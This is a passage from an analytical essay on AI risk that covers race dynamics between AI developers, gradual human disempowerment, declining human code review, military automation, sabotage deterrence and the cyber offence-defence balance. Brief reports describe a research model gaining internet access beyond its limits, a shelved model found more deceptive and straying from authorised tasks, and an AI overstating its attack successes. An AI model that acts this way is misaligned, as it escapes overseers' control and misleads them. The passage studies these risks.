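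Restriction would also leave fewer companies in control of AI and create weak points. If many products relied on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them. Similarly, in the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. A single theft can also make a policy ineffective if it depends on keeping a model secret. And if only a few companies had the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

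Resilience works best when the threat is whoever controls the security measures, because much of it has no central controller. An air filter in a hospital protects patients whoever governs the country, and a dictator can't use it to find dissidents. Some measures, however, collect information. A company that screens DNA orders knows what each laboratory buys, and a government could demand its records, but those records reveal far less than cameras worn by everyone would.

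Narayanan and Kapoor also want powerful AI to be widely available for defence, which would give courts, journalists and opposition parties their own AI services. The same policy would give those services to the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. That may be acceptable if a country can repair the damage from their attacks. But making other attacks survivable would not be enough if one of these people could kill billions despite every defence.

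Narayanan and Kapoor did not plan for that case. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and decline to look beyond a world where people and organisations remain in control. Drexler's superintelligent services could arrive much faster and be much more powerful than anything they considered. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and competing regulators, which they favour, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

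Changing course would be especially difficult with open models. Unlike a licensing law, which a government can repeal in a day, a model's release can't be undone once a million people have downloaded it. If that model turned out to contain a recipe for ruin, the government would have to find every copy, which would probably require something like Bostrom's surveillance system.

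## The objection that competition causes harm nobody intends

A government or company that knows it should change course may continue anyway because it expects its rivals to continue. The resulting harm is a structural risk, like the one facing the two states that each ran a flaw-finder on the other's networks.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

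Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

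*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

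Both teams would prefer a safer race. In the second case, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If the leader took full precautions and the follower let it win, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. The leader can anticipate this, so it cuts its precautions first.

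The size of the lead varies, and teams don't always know how their capabilities compare. The table gives the overall chance of disaster, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
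| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make these races more dangerous. Surprisingly, the races are safer when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Without that knowledge, a team has less to gain from cutting corners.

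This gives some support to Drexler's hope that uncertainty about who is ahead will discourage states from racing for dominance. But the model leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. So secrecy could both make laboratories more careful and make war more likely.

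### What safety means when the product is a service

Companies that sell AI services compete over many releases, whereas the race model has a single finishing line. A company might release a flaw-finder in March, lose customers to a better one in May and win them back in August. In this kind of race, safety means any precaution that delays a release or makes the product less convenient, such as testing the flaw-finder for longer, checking who the customers are, or letting software makers repair their flaws before anyone else can search for them. Even a flaw-finder that makes no errors would be unsafe if the company skipped these steps to beat a rival.

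Services should make the race less dangerous in some ways. A company that loses one round loses some sales but can try again, so enmity should be lower than in a race for control of the future. Drexler also argues that much of the human guidance an AI system needs is part of making a product people want. If so, a company gains little by skipping it. In the model, this is like widening the range of capabilities while the reward for cutting corners stays the same. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and full information, doubling the range lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, and doubling it again lowers the chance to 23%.

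On the other hand, a race with many rounds has many chances to go wrong. If each of twenty releases carried an independent 5% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one serious accident would be 64%. AI research is also one of the services, so winning one round may give a company better tools for the next. If it does, a small lead could grow, and companies would have reason to treat each round as if it were the last.

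### Whether leaders keep deciding

The companies and governments that use AI services also compete with one another, and they might gain an advantage by letting the services make decisions. Drexler's 2019 report addresses this in a section titled "Competitive pressures provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems". He grants that people will hand over tactical decisions where speed matters, such as guiding a missile or trading shares within a fraction of a second, because anyone who insists on approving each move will lose.

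Drexler argues that strategy is different because the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. A leader in a hurry could pick from a list of good plans by instinct, or approve a plan in advance that allows for very fast responses. American nuclear strategy already works like this: planners have revised it over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Handing over the choice itself would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

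In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that competition would displace human decision-makers. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out. The company would then combine its separate services into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

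How quickly this would happen depends on whether anyone can tell that the chief executive is making things worse. Suppose the AI's preferred option succeeds 80% of the time. The chief executive overrules it in one decision out of five, and those choices succeed only 60% of the time, so the company's overall success rate falls to 76%. If the decisions are about prices and there are thousands a day, the board will soon notice. But over a hundred strategic decisions, which may be more than a chief executive makes in an entire career, luck alone typically moves the rate by about four percentage points, as much as the overruling does.

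This favours Drexler, at least for rare and important choices. But boards don't wait for statistical proof before they dismiss people, and a widespread belief that AI makes better decisions might be enough to persuade them. Drexler suggests that leaders could be removed after losing the trust of more powerful people, and every chief executive answers to a board. His argument is stronger for heads of government, who are harder to replace.

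Leaders could also lose control while keeping their jobs. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A minister might check every recommendation from a planning service in the first year, one in ten in the third and none in the fifth. A test before launch might have found that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding would have depended on the minister continuing to check.

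Relying on advice isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, treats deference as harmless unless it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgments and actions that aren't really their own. A minister who stops checking a service that has always been right may govern better than before, but will be badly placed to notice if the service later starts to go wrong.

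### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from single leaders to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attack by AI systems. Economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and institutions that still depend on people may lose out to those that don't.

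In the economy, AI would replace workers first and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, it would produce more and more of what people read and watch, some of which might exploit their psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI could largely run an efficient state that leaves citizens little room to take part. Each change would reinforce the others, because wealth buys political influence and culture shapes what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

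This can happen without an AI agent that seeks power. A town council might buy one service to draft its budget, another to answer residents' letters and a third to summarise their complaints, each cheaper and better than the clerk it replaces. Ten years later, the council could still vote to take the work back, but nobody in the town hall would know how to do it, and lower taxes in neighbouring towns would put pressure on the council to keep its costs down.

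The loss of workers' bargaining power could leave a few owners and officials in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will still decide which films, news and companions sell. This could make a small number of people enormously powerful, but according to the essay, it probably would not disempower everyone.

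The same essay questions why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. With honest AI systems, those people would know what was coming, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a gradual danger gives people time to study it and respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

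This is a strong reply if honest advice reaches the people in charge and they act on it. But an assistant can do what its user wants and still leave out news the user would rather not hear. Leaders can also understand a danger and fail to act, as the slow response to climate change shows. A few dozen people should be able to reach agreement more easily than nearly two hundred governments, although each person would have more to gain by breaking it.

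*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. In this scenario, about twenty frontier AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the danger. People who insist on honest AI use less AI, start fewer companies and slowly lose their share of the economy. The scenario, which the essay considers perhaps plausible, depends on AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power.

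That is uncomfortably similar to the services model. Drexler expects that giving AI systems bounded tasks will remove most of their reasons to seek power, but he also expects competition for customers to produce services that please people while harming them. Services could therefore make a sudden takeover much less likely but do little to prevent a slow loss of judgment. If every service were honest and followed its client's considered wishes, the main danger would again be that the owners of the services held too much power.

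The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. He argues that in these scenarios feedback always makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people would notice, organise and fight back, and others would organise against them. People would also act on their expectations. Just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

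He is probably right that the process would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues describe. But opposition has to succeed before people lose the means to oppose, and it could also make a race worse. If two governments each believe the other is racing, both will race, even if neither wanted to at first.

### What has happened to human review

Software companies offer an early test of whether people keep checking work once AI produces far more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed code changes. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

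Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%, and the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

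He and colleagues link the rise in output to developers' growing use of AI tools. The company handled the extra volume partly through more human review, but mostly by shifting review to machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to shrink in this way. Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and fixes after release didn't rise suddenly. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Still, a company that saw only these figures would have little reason to return that work to human reviewers.

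*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI to review code still had difficulty with the volume. Interviews suggested that the growing volume had pushed people to adopt AI review. Of the respondents who described how they used it, 79% had asked AI to help them understand a change or guide their review. Many of them were therefore still involved in reviewing, but partly through an AI system's account of the code.

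The same thing is happening at companies that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its AI led 26% of its research and development work. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise and approve the work without understanding it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

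This is evidence against Drexler's expectation that oversight can keep up, although not against his narrower claim about strategy. Checking code falls between tactics and strategy. The people at these companies still choose what to build, but if they no longer understand what they have built, they will base their next choices on AI systems' descriptions of it.

### Military decisions

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to hand decisions over to AI, but also the strongest reasons to keep them in human hands. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The distinction between tactical and strategic decisions could then break down when it matters most. For example, firing back at a single ship is a tactical decision, but if it starts a war between nuclear powers,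 it is also a strategic decision of the greatest importance.

Several nuclear states have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, as Drexler would predict. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would maintain that control. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed, and a weak state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want a similar system. Rendall and colleagues also worry that commanders could rely too heavily on AI that adversaries have learned to manipulate.

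*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It suggests tracking military decisions over time to look for trends. An army could, for example, record how often officers reject an AI system's recommendations and how long they spend considering them. A falling rejection rate might only mean that the recommendations had improved, so the army would also need to test officers with deliberately bad ones.

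Competition between suppliers adds to the pressure, as the Pentagon's turn to OpenAI after the dispute with Anthropic suggests.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is some evidence that competition doesn't always stop companies from being cautious. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also began requiring one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model's release. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*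 (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

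A company in a close race gave up time and a finished product, which a simple reading of the race model would not predict. The race model allows for this if enmity is low, or if precautions put a company at little disadvantage. A company also has more to lose from its own accident than the race model assumes, since customers and regulators will blame it in particular. But the September pause lasted eleven days and came after an AI model had already got out of its limits, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The evidence would be much stronger if a company stopped for a year while its rivals overtook it.

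### Slowing the race by agreement

One remedy that follows from the race model is to lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging teams. In the table, going from five teams to two at an enmity of 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 83% to 67% when everyone knows everything, and a single team would have nobody to race against. But a single team would have sole use of the strongest services, which is why Davidson and colleagues warned against combining AI development into one national project. Teams can avoid this trade-off by staying separate and binding themselves to the same precautions, if they can check one another's compliance.

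Bodkin and colleagues propose one such precaution. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and how the code behaves thoroughly, but the findings only in general terms, and they would not be expected to explain everything that happens inside a model. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it. If they failed repeatedly, their unit would lose its authority to release products.

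Such audits would address the decline in human review, and auditors would need to examine only a sample of the work. But audits would slow a company down, so a company that was alone in adopting them would lose ground to its rivals. They make most sense as a rule for every company, or as a condition that large customers and insurers impose on every company.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety on its own and in co-operation with others, and avoid provoking a race. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint could prevent a race that the United States would otherwise start out of fear. But if China is bent on racing, restraint would shorten the American lead, which in the race model leaves less room for safety. Much therefore depends on how well each side can see what the other is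 doing, and AI services might help by monitoring agreements.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to discourage racing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would tolerate a rival's bid for dominance through AI. The threatened power would sabotage the project, first with spies and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since every state can expect this, none has much to gain from the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states be clear about how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

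Drexler's deterrence argument concerns an attempt to take over the world, which other powers would probably notice and resist. MAIM would have to work much earlier, while a rival was still training its systems. In the race model, MAIM lowers the value of winning, because a leader that expects sabotage can't count on keeping its lead. It also gives the follower the option of attacking the leader instead of cutting its own precautions.

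In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would know when to attack. A state that misses a secret project will attack too late, and one that misreads an ordinary project may start a needless war. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether sabotage would stop a rival for long. A nuclear war would destroy both sides, but a company that loses a data centre may still have its researchers, its methods and copies of its models elsewhere.

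AI services would make the problem of timing worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a bid for dominance that a rival could recognise and interrupt. In Drexler's model, AI research speeds up across many systems that each do a bounded part of the work, often on the same machines that serve ordinary customers. There may be no single project to attack and no single day when progress becomes intolerable. If AI led 26% of a company's research in one month and 30% in the next, deciding which figure should count as an act of aggression would be hard. One researcher in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for.

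MAIM could still make a government hesitate before announcing an all-out race, which would help. But its threat of sabotage is credible only while attackers can get through a rival's defences. If superintelligent security services made data centres almost impossible to break into, states would be safer from theft and sabotage, but the leading state would have less reason to fear being stopped.

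## Whether defence keeps up with attack when both sides have the same services

Security services could make data centres that hard to break into only if they kept ahead of the services that attackers use. Drexler's answer to misuse depends on the same condition, because his security programme assumes that defenders can find the possible attacks first and build enough to block them. But a service that finds security flaws works just as well for attackers as for defenders. If AI improved both sides equally, it isn't obvious which would gain.

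### When more effort helps the attacker

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent the attack. One common definition treats it as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attacking forces can beat $1 million of defences, $6 million should beat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change when both sides spend more on the same things.

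A wall along half of a border does little because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. Germany invaded France in 1940 by going round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France's defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

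In their model of an invasion, more forces on both sides help the attacker until the defender has enough to cover every gap. The border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division from each side. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any point, and the defender can't tell where the attack will come. If each side has one division, the defender has to spread it thinly, and the attacker can get 0.8 of a division across at a single point. With two divisions each, 1.2 get across. With four each, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five each, none get across, because half a division guards every crossing.

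Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each search it, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The defender repairs whatever it finds at once. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws on average, and the defender has missed each of them with probability 1 − *p*, so the attacker ends up with

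100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

flaws that it can use. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when *p* is 0.5, 9 again when *p* is 0.9, and about 1 when *p* is 0.99. Better tools for everyone would therefore make software less safe at first and much safer later.

This helps to explain an old disagreement about whether defenders should look for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the computer scientist Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers have rarely found the flaws that defenders repair, so the repairs hardly reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. In the example, that is true when *p* is 0.1, because the defender's repairs remove only one of the attacker's ten flaws, but not when *p* is 0.9, because they remove 81 of 90.

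A system left with an average of one flaw is still unsafe if one is enough to break in. When *p* is 0.99, there is a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, and *p* has to reach 0.999 before the chance falls below 10%. Building systems so that breaking in takes more than one flaw helps a great deal. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. With *p* at 0.99, an attacker who needed four flaws would have about a 2% chance of finding them.

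The example also assumes that the two sides search independently, which is unlikely if they use the same services. If *p* is 0.5 but the defender has found 40 of the attacker's 50 flaws instead of 25, the attacker is left with 10. If both sides got identical lists, the attacker would be left with none. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours defenders, and they think automated tools may overlap more than human experts do. Equal access to the same flaw-finder could therefore be quite safe, but it would give attackers a reason to look for a different one.

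### Slow repairs and unequal access

Repairs are rarely immediate. If defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number of flaws the attacker can use becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*). The table shows the result for three values of *r*.

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | Half repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
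| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 50 |

The attacker's stock is largest when *p* equals 1/(2*r*). If defenders repair in time no more than half of the flaws they find, *p* never passes that point, and every improvement in flaw-finding helps the attacker.

The example assumes the program has a fixed 100 flaws, and new ones would also weaken the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than developers add new ones. Developers who write twice as much code with AI may add flaws faster, although AI could also catch more of them before release.

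The balance also depends on which side has better access to the services. If defenders find 90% of 100 flaws and attackers find 50%, attackers are left with 5 they can exploit, compared with 45 if the percentages are swapped. Even a temporary lead helps defenders. When both sides improve together from 10% to 90%, the number of flaws left to attackers rises to 25 before falling to 9. If defenders reach 90% first and repair what they find, the number drops to 1 and then climbs to 9 as attackers catch up, so it never reaches the dangerous peak of 25.

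### Who gets time to prepare

Drexler's programme relies on a lead of this kind, which he called unopposed preparation. In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Dai asked where the unopposed period would come from, since somebody could assemble an AGI agent from services, or have services design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Drexler had argued only that services *can* come first, and Dai did not expect them to come first by a significant margin.

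Shah suggested that agents with long-term goals might be harder to build, because the training methods of the time produced systems that looked only a limited time ahead. Dai saw no reason why the breakthrough needed for such agents should come later than the others that comprehensive services would need. Drexler's world would already include services that make long-term plans, and someone in a hurry could remove the parts that make those plans readable to people and let machines carry them out. Shah agreed that the question was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

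The objection is even stronger for human misuse, since a thief can use services as soon as they are on sale. Defenders get time to prepare only if whoever has the best services withholds them from everyone else for a while.

Dai has a related worry that protective services may arrive after the simpler ones that enable harm. This fits software well, because a service that looks for flaws only has to show that an attack works, while a repair has to stop the attack without breaking anything else. Thousands of organisations then have to install the repair.

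### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a lead. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

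Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A jump of that size suggests that earlier searches had missed most of the findable flaws. In the 100-flaw example, this is the situation in which attackers have the most to gain from better tools.

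Repairs were much slower. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of these, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

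That is 14%, but the count was early. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, most of that time had not passed, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If 14% were the final share, and each side could find 90% of the flaws, attackers would have about 79 of every 100 to use. Anthropic did acknowledge a bottleneck. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and anyone who stole that list would not have to find those flaws themselves.

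Companies that repaired their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers for repairs. The share of flaws repaired in time therefore depends at least as much on staff and money as on AI. Anthropic accordingly set out in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its help from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

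These are a developer's figures about its own model. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview did better than any other model tested on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of the ability to exploit flaws. The model may have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. If so, its advance helped defenders less than the totals suggest, because defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers also have to turn them into working attacks.

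The defenders' lead was also short. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon and said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release one. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. That was nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, less than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to repair a single flaw. Defenders kept part of their advantage because safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

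### Attacks so far

People have already used AI services to attack organisations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding service to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish the data unless they paid. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same service against about thirty companies and government agencies. The AI did most of the work, and the group got into a small number of its targets. The AI sometimes reported successes it had not had, and without those errors the group might have got into more.

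Anthropic could report these cases because the attackers were using its service. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a provider, so there are probably more cases than the known ones. The known cases also don't show how much the attackers would have achieved without AI.

Official warnings became more urgent in 2026. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covers a June statement in which intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote that the timeline "is not years, it is months". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

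Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences. The letter also says that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, according to a passage quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Both the warning and this more hopeful claim are consistent with the 100-flaw example, but they are forecasts, and some of the companies that signed sell AI, security products or both.

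### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A flaw in cryptography can affect nearly everyone, not just the users of one program, because the same few methods keep messages secret and prove who sent them across most of the internet. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

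Two days earlier, Britain's NCSC had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The December findings show how much a security proof can leave out, though they don't refute the proofs for operating systems that Drexler pointed to. Suppose an operating system with such a proof installs only updates that carry its maker's digital signature. If an attacker learns to forge the signature, the system will install the attacker's update and give the attacker control of the computer. The proof will still hold, because the system will have done what its specification requires.

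Proofs can rule out some dangerous errors. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. A proof that the library's code was correct might have prevented that. But most proofs about public-key cryptography, the kind that lets strangers communicate securely, show only that breaking a method is as hard as solving some mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that the problem itself is hard. People believe it is hard because experts have tried for decades to solve it and failed, but AI can now try much harder.

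People can also prove the wrong thing. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which discusses an earlier set of codebreaking results, computer-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and human experts often have to check the statement. No proof so far has shown that a whole system, including its cryptography, hardware and users, is unhackable.

The remedy for the December weaknesses is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant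 encryption*. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive networks to identify equipment they could not patch.

Even a quick repair wouldn't undo all of the damage. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A bank that replaces its cryptography still can't retrieve messages that somebody recorded last year.

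The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better moment for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already changing its cryptography and can test the replacements before relying on them. In July, Mythos Preview had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes that attack and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in operation. A weakness found in a proposal is much easier to deal with than one found after billions of devices have adopted the method.

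Green's hope depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems together. At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack poses no practical risk today, but the company said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. This work is separate from the December findings, but it suggests that organisations should be able to change their cryptography repeatedly, since one move may not be enough.

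The companies also didn't say in the announcement whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, AI systems probably find similar things, which helps defenders who look first, but a rival laboratory could soon find them too. Secrecy would then delay attackers by months, which is too short because the repair takes years.

### Weapons and germs

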